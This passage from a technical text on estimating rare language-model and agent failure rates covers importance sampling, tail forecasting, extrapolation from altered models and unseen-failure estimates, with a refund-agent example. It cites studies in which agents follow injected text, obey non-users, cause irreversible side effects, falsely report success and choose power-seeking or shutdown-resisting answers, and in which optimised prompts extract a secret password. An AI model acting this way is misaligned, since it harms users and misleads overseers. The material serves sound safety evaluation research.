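The toxic-story test fixes the prompt and measures how often the model's random word choices lead to failure. A complete response either counts as a failure or doesn't, so the ideal sampler would produce only failures, with the same relative frequencies as the original model. Building that sampler would require already knowing all the failures, so researchers approximate it in several ways.

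Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of the model. They measure how its internal activations differ between safe and unsafe examples, and add that difference while the model writes. Each response from the unsafe version then gets the weight

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

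On long responses, this product of per-token ratios has the same weakness as the weights for an old log. Evaluators can limit it by blending the two models, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens so that all later ratios equal 1.

Ordinary tests would have missed most of these failures. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. With randomness turned off, the model's single response was harmful for 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74%. Their method matched the rates from such large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This comparison can't confirm estimates as low as one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary responses would contain only one failure on average. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the grader. If one response in 10,000 is harmful,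 a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about ten times as many false alarms as real failures.

A precise failure probability for one prompt is also a poor guide to how often the system will fail in deployment. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to evade the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for deployment therefore has to average over the ways people actually ask.

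Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method adapted from statistical physics that doesn't need an unsafe model. Their program takes a complete story, cuts it at a random point, and has the original model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that favours extreme values of some score by a known amount. The program repeats this many times at several strengths of this bias, then combines the results and corrects for the bias. They used it to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read.

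Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million texts, which let them study texts with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples, according to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. No ordinary sample could confirm a probability that small. Many of the least readable stories were a syllable repeated dozens of times. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, and they think those estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

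Yang and colleagues tested this method by estimating the probability that a given token appears in the next ten tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model. They could calculate these probabilities independently to check the estimates. The method worked for probabilities of about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 87,000. For three rarer tokens, with probabilities of 1 in 560,000 or lower, it never produced the event and so estimated zero. The method was a rival to their own, and they did not tune its settings for each event, so others might get better results. The program had a useful score to guide it, based on the probability that the model gave the token at each step. Yang and colleagues suggest that a program that rewrites one ending at a time can still have trouble finding the few, isolated texts that contain a very rare event, and that it can pass its usual convergence check without finding any.

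Their own method trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. For single tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, it used less than 1/800 of the computation that ordinary sampling needs, even counting training. The method saves computation overall only if it reduces sampling by more than training adds. The next table shows three of their harder events, in which GPT-2 Small had to produce three given words in order within ten tokens. The sample counts are how many samples each method needs to estimate the true probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time.

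| Words | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the trained copy | Ordinary cost ÷ total cost of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

For the most common event, the method needed about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling once training was included. These events are also much simpler than an agent deleting a database, and nobody has an independently verified probability of such a deletion to check an estimate against.

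### Failures the sampler never reaches

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval. Suppose the refund shop runs 3,800 trials, half of them on the risky 1% of requests. It believes that the other requests fail 0.001% of the time, but they fail 0.1% of the time, which makes the true overall rate about 0.2%. There is a 15% chance that the 1,900 trials on those other requests contain no failures. The usual calculation then gives an estimate of about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.086% to 0.114%. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation among the risky requests.

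The shop can protect itself by analyzing the two groups separately. By the rule of three, 1,900 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.16% in the supposedly safe group, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.26%.

A learned sampler may neglect a group of cases that nobody has named and that has no trials. As with old logs, the problem may not show up in the effective sample size. Yang and colleagues point out that the failures found can have nearly equal weights even when a more common way of failing never appears.

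An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They aimed two importance samplers at highly toxic stories, and both estimated the probability of such stories to within 8% of the reference value. They then loosened the definition of toxic, which made toxic stories more than six times as common, and reused the same samples. Both estimates were about 60% too low, because the samplers had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. The method that uses weighted copies of unfinished stories was within 15%, because it always generates text with the original model.

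As a precaution, evaluators often draw some of the trials from the deployment distribution. If a fifth of the trials come from it, no weight can exceed 5, so a single overlooked failure can't dominate the estimate. Those trials can also expose a failure that the sampler was designed to skip, but only if it is common enough to turn up. If 1,000 ordinary trials show no failures outside the regions the sampler already covers, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the overlooked failure rate, three times the rate the shop set out to measure.

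## Extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in tests

Importance sampling still has to produce the failures it measures. If a test produces none, its results may still show how close the system came to failing, and a tester can extrapolate from there. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the queries people send to a language model. Each query has its own probability of causing a failure, and the highest of these probabilities tends to rise as more queries arrive. Jones and colleagues found the rise regular enough to forecast.

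### The worst of many queries

Suppose the refund shop collects 1,000 messages from people seeking refunds they aren't owed. For each message it estimates *p*, the probability that the agent pays, and converts it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher risk. However high the score, the probability it stands for is below 1, so extrapolating scores can't produce an impossible forecast.

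Let *S*(ψ) be the fraction of all such messages that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The extrapolation assumes that each time the score rises by a fixed amount, the number of messages that reach it falls by the same factor. This assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a tail of this form. Jones and colleagues chose this form partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so only tests can show whether it fits.

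The tester fits *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores. The score that one message in *n* exceeds then follows from setting *S* to 1/*n*:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives this form. The original paper has the opposite sign for *b*, which doesn't follow from its previous line.

In a test of 1,000 messages, the ten highest scores run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. If the fit gives *a* = −4.6 and *b* = −13.8, the expected highest score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in messages.

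| Messages | Score of the worst message | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The last two rows are forecasts. If the shop had tried each of its 1,000 messages once, it would have had a more than 90% chance of seeing no failures.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among *n* queries, as in the table. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. A 50% threshold corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about one message in 5.4 million. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each query once. For 10,000 messages, it is about 46% if the line also holds for lower scores, although the worst message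 has only a 6.6% chance of causing a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 subjects, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

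The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecasts for extreme ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. Accuracy also depended on the size of the test. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

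The next table converts the average errors, which the researchers measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Quantity | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The average error was a factor of 47, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and a large relative error in a tiny probability rarely matters. The average absolute error in worst-query risk was below 2 percentage points.

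The probabilities were tiny partly because most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence. A model's token probabilities give that chance in a single pass. Estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, which uses much more compute. But a harmful answer in different words counts as safe under the exact-sentence measure.

A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in them. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst query already tested would remain the worst. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This test is better evidence for practical use than the larger experiment, though it extrapolates less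 far.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and forecast how likely the model would be to choose that answer under the worst prompt. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The method's advantage was much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no tested prompt had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 50%. The average error there was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

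A tester can avoid assuming any shape for the tail if the test already contains queries as bad as those of interest. If a share *F*(τ) of test queries have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the worst of the other 70% in this way, and the forecasts were close to the observed values. But the formula gives zero for any τ above the highest probability in the test, so estimating beyond that point requires an assumption about the tail.

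### Why the line misses

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. Changing the refund shop's slope by that much in either direction, while keeping the 1.1% at 1,000 messages, moves the forecast for 100,000 messages from 19% to 10% or 31%.

Schwarzer and Niekum work out why the forecasts also tend to be too high. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on the fit's logarithmic scale, the actual rate is about one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is hardly affected (the method assumes one in 100, and the actual average is one in 105). Because the method makes the top scores look more common than they are, the fitted line rises too steeply. In the refund example, the average bias between 1,000 and 10,000 messages is about 0.17 in score, enough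 to turn a true 4% into a forecast of 6.6%. Assigning different rarities to the ten scores would remove this bias but not the random error.

If the true tail bends, the forecast will be too high when the scores level off beyond the test and too low when they rise faster than the fitted line.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare group of queries that the test misses. Suppose one message in 5,000 uses a new scam that fools the refund agent 60% of the time. A test of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing no such message, but 100,000 messages would contain about 20. If the test misses the scam, the ten highest scores would show no sign of it and the line would describe only the other messages. The shop would then forecast a worst case of 19% when the true figure is at least 60%.

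Forecasts can be too low when the prompts come from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found that forecasts were too low only a third of the time. The difference may be because a single model wrote Jones and colleagues' queries from the same instructions, which probably made the queries more alike than those of real users.

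### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no better way of fitting the line will help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. Their training repeats four steps:

1. Split a large set of queries at random into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the fit set.
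3. Compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the deployment set.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, Σ *w*ⱼ (forecast of the *j*-th highest score − actual *j*-th highest score)².

The sum covers the deployment scores beyond the range of the fit set, and the weights *w*ⱼ count each tenfold increase in deployment size equally.

A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its fit scores until the line reached the bad cases. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore applies only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a query's risk score.

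The first experiment was a password game. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, received a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% ended with text that a search program had optimised to make the model leak it. A fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these optimised prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

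In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps and the rest had none. The risk score was how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts. "Correction" means a linear adjustment of the forecasts, learned from the training sets.

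| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Training directly for safety or performance | below 6 | 15 |
| Correction alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, with correction | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct training, with correction | below 6 | 26 |

Cutting squared error 60-fold cuts the error itself roughly eightfold. In the grid, ordinary training improved the forecast just as much before the researchers added the correction.

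In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so forecasting it accurately afterwards has little practical value. Training can also reduce the forecast error by narrowing the spread of scores instead of straightening the tail. In a harder version of the game, the squared error fell 185-fold, but after adjusting for the narrower spread, the error was five times larger than before training.

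Schwarzer and Niekum developed a gentler version that keeps the scores near their original values and limits how far training can squeeze them. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Forecasts on the toxic prompts improved for 33 of 40 new sets. Most of this gain remained after adjusting for squeezing. These figures are less impressive, but they are better evidence that training can make a model's failures more predictable.

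A model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without reducing the risk. Here the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a check of 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, the original leaked the password in 388 and the trained version in none.

The method requires a training set about as large as the deployment it simulates, so it is useful mainly when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests. The rare group must also appear somewhere in the training data. If the refund shop has no examples of the new scam, a random split cannot put one in the deployment set.

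### Extrapolating from altered models

Another approach keeps the query fixed and changes the model. Pernice and Aranguri proposed this in May 2026 in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They used Qwen 3 4B and an altered copy from which someone had removed the internal signal for refusing requests. At each step, both models score every possible next token, and the method blends the scores:

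blended score = α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (altered model's score).

At α = 0 the blend is the altered model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The tester measures how often blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolates to α = 1. Suppose the blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.8. The rate falls tenfold with each 0.2 increase in α, so the forecast for the original model is 0.03%.

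Pernice and Aranguri tried this on a standard set of 200 harmful requests. They kept the requests that the original model had refused in all 100 attempts, then tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It also beat importance sampling, though the version they tested sampled directly from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, the result doesn't show whether the estimated probabilities were accurate.

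Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the size directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, so a failure was a piece of insecure code. To make failures common again, they reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to each token's probability and pushed it further:

log *p*_α = log *p*_before + α × (log *p*_before − log *p*_after) + a constant.

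Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the model before fine-tuning. Larger values make insecure code more frequent.

Their method needs failures from only one value of α. The slope of the log failure rate equals the average, over the failures found there, of how fast each failure's log-probability changes with α. The token probabilities already provide this. With slope *s* measured at α*, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

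failure rate at α* × e^(−*s*(α* + 1)).

In one example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the fine-tuned model would fail once in about 95,000 attempts. If the slope were 10% lower, it would fail once in 37,000, so an extrapolation this long is very sensitive to small errors in the slope.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three. The largest errors came from longer programs, where one estimate was five times too high and another eight times too low. Importance sampling, using the same runs on those programs, gave one estimate that was 77 times too low. It did badly when the altered model failed in different ways from the real one, and slightly better than extrapolation when the failures were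 nearly the same. A tester can't tell in advance which case applies, because that requires seeing the real model's failures.

Both methods assume that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line all the way to the real model. Pernice and Aranguri describe this as an observed pattern that may not hold in other settings. Direct counts support the pattern only for one 8-billion-parameter model on short coding tasks, at failure rates high enough to count.

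The alteration must also make the failure being estimated more common. A version of the refund agent that ignores its rules would pay more bad claims, but it might not cause more double payments if those come from a delay in the payment system. In that case, the line could not be used to estimate how often double payments happen.

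## Sorting failures into kinds and allowing for unseen ones

A failure rate counts wrongly refusing a refund the same as paying one twice. Suppose the shop tests two agents on 1,000 requests each, and both fail 21 times.

| | Wrongly refused | Paid against the rules | Paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent B | 2 | 4 | 15 |

Agents A and B both have a failure rate of 2.1%. Agent A's failures are mostly misapplied rules, which clearer instructions might fix, and a customer it turns away can complain and still get the money. Agent B's failures are mostly repeats of payments that have already gone through. These cost the shop money directly, and fixing them probably requires changing the payment software.

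### Several outcomes instead of two

An outcome model can give a probability to each kind of failure instead of one probability to failure in general. If every trial ends in exactly one of the outcomes 0 (success), 1, …, *K*, with probabilities that add up to 1, the counts in *n* independent trials follow the *multinomial* distribution:

P(*n*₀, …, *n*_K) = [*n*! / (*n*₀! × … × *n*_K!)] × *p*₀^*n*₀ × … × *p*_K^*n*_K.

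Grouping all outcomes except one turns this back into the binomial formula, so the Clopper–Pearson interval works for each kind of failure separately. Agent A's three double payments give a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. If the shop wants 95% confidence that all three of its intervals contain the true rates, it can divide the 5% error allowance among them. The interval for double payments then runs from 0.04% to 1.0%. Sorting failures into more kinds leaves fewer of each, which makes each rate less certain.

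An assessor can learn the same probabilities from features of the task. It calculates a score *s*ₖ for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities with

P(outcome *k* | context) = e^*s*ₖ / Σ e^*s*ⱼ.

This again assumes that the outcomes exclude each other. If one run can both break a rule and pay twice, the tester should fit a separate yes-or-no model for each kind of failure, and their probabilities may add up to more than the overall failure rate.

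### Finding failure modes and testing them

Testers usually find failure modes by reading the records of failed runs. A list written in advance will miss new behaviour, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Broad labels are a poor guide to causes. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories, and 264 fell under "incomplete". When they grouped the failures by cause instead, those 264 were spread over 163 groups. Some agents had planned a tool call but never made it, while others had kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the file.

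ProbeAgent is an automated method for finding such causes and testing them. It uses a few defined terms. A *probe* is a runnable test with an environment, an instruction, a program that checks the result, and a reference solution. An *explanation* of a failure names the wrong or missing action, the point where it happened, the condition that triggered it, and what the agent should have done. A *sibling* is a new probe that keeps the suspected trigger but changes other things, such as the subject or the file format. The method has five steps:

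1. Build a probe from a benchmark task. Check that the reference solution passes, that doing nothing fails, and that the checker tests what the instruction asks for.
2. Run the agent, and have a language model explain each failure.
3. Build siblings, normally three, and run the same agent on them.
4. Have a language model judge whether the same error recurs. Count it as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings.
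5. Group failures with similar causes, and write a description that fits every failure in the group but none of the most similar failures outside it.

Huang and colleagues applied this to 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. They collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups and obtained usable descriptions for 536. Two people checked a sample of 30 failures, accepting 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejecting 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups.

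The explanations of single failures held up less well. Of the 119 that reached sibling testing, 25 had too few siblings to judge. Of the other 94, 48 had errors that recurred in no siblings, 26 had errors that recurred in too few, and only 20 had errors that recurred in enough. A plausible explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence of a general fault.

Testing three siblings isn't conclusive, though. The search ran each environment three times and counted a sibling if the error recurred at least once. An agent that makes an error in 10% of all attempts has a 39% chance of avoiding it in nine attempts. Every sibling also contains the suspected trigger, so recurrence doesn't show that the error would stop without it. The refund shop would have to run the same requests with and without the delay to find out whether the delay causes double payments.

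The tests also need checking. In 1,451 rounds of building probes, running the reference solution and an idle agent exposed 349 bad candidates, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed this first check. The most common defect was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Even after this screening, a manual check of 20 environments found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

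### Grading each run twice

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, did compare tasks with and without a suspected cause of failure. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps, and added up to four hazards to each:

- *Authority:* someone other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- *Injection:* text hidden in a record asks for an unrelated action.
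- *Boundary:* a text invites the agent to change something in an app the task doesn't involve.
- *Fault:* an action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

Each task came in a clean version, a version with each hazard alone, and a version with all the hazards that fitted it. The instruction and the correct result stayed the same. The *cost* of a hazard is

1 − (pass rate with the hazard / pass rate without it),

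calculated on the same tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 92% of clean tasks but only 25% with the authority hazard, a cost of 73%. Across 16 models, the average cost was 42% for authority, 22% for fault, 19% for boundary and 10% for injection.

AppWorld's own checker decided whether each run passed. A second program looked for seven failure modes in every run, including those that passed. The table shows the percentage of runs with each mode, averaged over the models.

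| Failure mode | Clean tasks | All hazards together |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed someone else over the user | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Followed an injected instruction | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Tried to change an app outside the task | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Mishandled an uncertain error | 0.0 | 48.9 |
| Caused an irreversible side effect | 1.5 | 20.0 |
| Claimed success or an action falsely | 27.4 | 61.4 |
| Stopped without reporting back | 0.2 | 0.5 |

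The pass rate did not fully reflect this. With the fault hazard alone, agents mishandled the error in up to 49.7% of runs, for example by repeating an action without checking whether it had worked, but the average pass rate fell by only 13 points, from 69.5% to 56.6%. In about half of the mishandled runs, the app rejected the repeated request and no harm followed. If a payment system didn't block duplicates, a refund agent that repeated requests in this way would pay customers twice.

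False claims rose mostly because more runs failed. Agents claimed success in 81% of failed runs on clean tasks and 88% of failed runs on tasks with all the hazards, so they were only slightly more likely to misreport a given failure.

With all the hazards present, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The five models that did best on clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, and the five weakest from 44.0% to 19.5%. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points, but the weakest lost a larger share of their clean passes (56%, compared with 50%). The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth place to first.

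An agent can avoid a hazard by never seeing it. The injected text reached the agent in 56% of runs with all the hazards, and agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs but 19.5% of those where they saw it. A change that makes an agent read more of its messages could therefore raise its failure rate, even if the agent is no more likely to follow injected text that it sees.

The researchers deliberately added the hazards, so these figures don't forecast failure rates in use. If the authority hazard turned up in one task in 100, its average effect would be to lower a pass rate of 69.5% by only about 0.3 points. The effect also depends on the details of each hazard. Injection removed 3.6% of clean passes when the text was in an email and 24.3% when it was in a text message.

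### Reading correctly but acting wrongly

An agent that chooses the wrong action may have misunderstood the situation, or understood it and chosen badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, separated these possibilities for 17 fast models, most of them built to pick an action from a list without writing out their reasoning. They added GPT-6.1, which reasons first, for comparison. They asked each model what to do next in 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. They also asked factual questions about the same situations, such as whether the last action had worked, without showing the model its other answers.

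The overall error rate then splits into two conditional ones:

P(wrong action) = P(all facts right) × P(wrong action | all facts right) + P(some fact wrong) × P(wrong action | some fact wrong).

For JEV, a commercial model, this gives

0.833 × 0.208 + 0.167 × 0.381 = 0.237.

| Model | Wrong actions | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts right | Wrong action when some fact wrong | Share of errors made with all facts right |
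|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 11.6% | 94.3% | 10.5% | 29.9% | 85% |
| JEV | 23.7% | 83.3% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 73% |
| Torchcast-27B | 32.2% | 85.8% | 29.5% | 48.3% | 79% |
| Kev-9B | 37.4% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 47.5% | 49% |

Torchcast-27B and Kev-9B have fairly similar error rates, but reading more accurately would help Kev-9B much more. Every model in the table was more likely to act wrongly after misreading a fact than after reading it correctly. The last column can obscure this, since most errors in the stronger models follow correct reading, largely because those models seldom misread anything.

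If JEV answers questions correctly and then acts wrongly, the decision itself isn't necessarily at fault, since the questions may have left out a fact that mattered. To rule this out, the researchers built 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked about fully determined the right action. JEV chose correctly 79% of the time when given the full history and every time when given only a list of the facts. Adding its earlier answers to the history raised its score to 97%, but doing so on a sample of the original situations added only about 2 points. In the household tasks, telling JEV the next sub-goal helped far more than giving it extra facts.

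Some actions recorded as errors were as good as the listed answer. In one of the simulators, a text-based cooking game, this was true of 96% of the actions marked wrong that GPT-6.1 chose after reading correctly. Errors that follow a misreading can also do more harm than errors that follow a correct reading. Among the better fast models, 20% of the wrong actions after a misreading in that game made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% after a correct reading.

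### Estimating the chance of an unseen failure mode

Testers may not yet have seen every kind of failure, however carefully they sort the ones they have. Suppose the shop runs its improved agent on 10,000 requests and records 12 failures of eight kinds. Five kinds occurred once, two occurred twice and one occurred three times. The *Good–Turing* estimate uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to predict how likely the next trial is to show a new kind. According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

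Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a trial shows failure mode *i*. The probability of seeing that mode exactly once in *n* trials is *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. If *f*₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once, its expected value divided by *n* is therefore

E[*f*₁] / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

For the next trial to show a new mode, that mode must be absent from all *n* trials and then appear. The probability of this, averaged over all possible records, is

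Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ in each term, which is almost 1 for a rare mode. So the estimate is

P(next trial shows a new mode) ≈ *f*₁ / *n* = 5 / 10,000 = 0.05%.

The agent's overall failure rate is 0.12%, so about five of every 12 future failures would be of a kind the shop has not seen. The estimated rate of such failures, 0.05%, is rough. Its error is about 0.03 percentage points by a standard approximation, √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice.

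*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) explains that this is different from asking how many unseen modes exist, or how many more a longer test would find. An older formula that the paper analyses predicts that a second test of the same length would find *f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − … new modes, which here is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4.

Böhme brought the method to software testing. He used a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software, on a library for reading images. He counted the different paths that inputs took through the code, rather than failure modes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance that the next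 input would cause a crash was no higher than these figures.

That limit applies only to inputs the fuzzer can produce. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to people using a test version of a product, which is closer to what a shop needs. Its upper bound, *f*₁/*n*, holds only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs.

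The derivation assumes independent trials with fixed probabilities, which doesn't hold for a search that adapts to what it finds. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates were far too low for such a search, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. ProbeAgent's search is also adaptive, so its counts can't give a valid estimate, but they do show how much the result depends on how failures are grouped. When its 1,244 failures are sorted into 565 groups, 361 groups contain a single failure, and the formula would give a 29% chance that the next failure is of a new kind. A stricter grouping produced 659 groups, about three quarters of them with one failure, which would raise the figure to 40%.

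Another problem arises when one run shows several new modes at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program whose hundredth run enters a long stretch of new code. The record now holds 1,021 pieces of code seen once, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth of what it had been.

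Even a perfect estimate of the chance of an unseen kind of failure would not measure harm. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their estimate counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch. If the refund shop handles 100,000 requests a year, a 0.05% chance per request means about 50 failures a year of kinds that never appeared in testing. Those failures would cost $50 in total if each cost $1 and $500,000 if each cost $10,000, but the estimate from the 10,000 test requests would be the same.

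## Reliability over many steps, attempts and copies

The refund agent's failure rate of 2.1% applies to a single request. The shop will handle thousands, and the combined effect of the failures depends on how they are related.

### Many uses

If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, the expected number of failures in *n* uses is *np*. This holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one is

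1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every use succeeds.

An owner budgeting for corrections to 1,000 requests needs the expected number of failures, 21. The chance of at least one failure is practically 100%, which doesn't help set the budget. The chance of at least one failure matters when a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose one request in a million leads the agent to leak the shop's customer records. Over 100,000 requests a year, the expected number of leaks is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Over ten years, the expected number rises to 1 and the chance to 63%.

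An average failure rate can give the wrong answer here. Suppose each user sends the agent ten requests of one type, and 90% of users have routine requests. The chance that a user gets ten successes is

0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.88¹⁰ = 0.84,

but the average success rate gives 0.979¹⁰ = 0.81. Neither figure describes the users with disputed requests, who have only a 28% chance of ten successes. The average would be right if every request were a fresh draw from the mix. When each user's requests are alike, the expected number of failures per user is still 0.21, but the failures fall on fewer users.

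### Several attempts at one task

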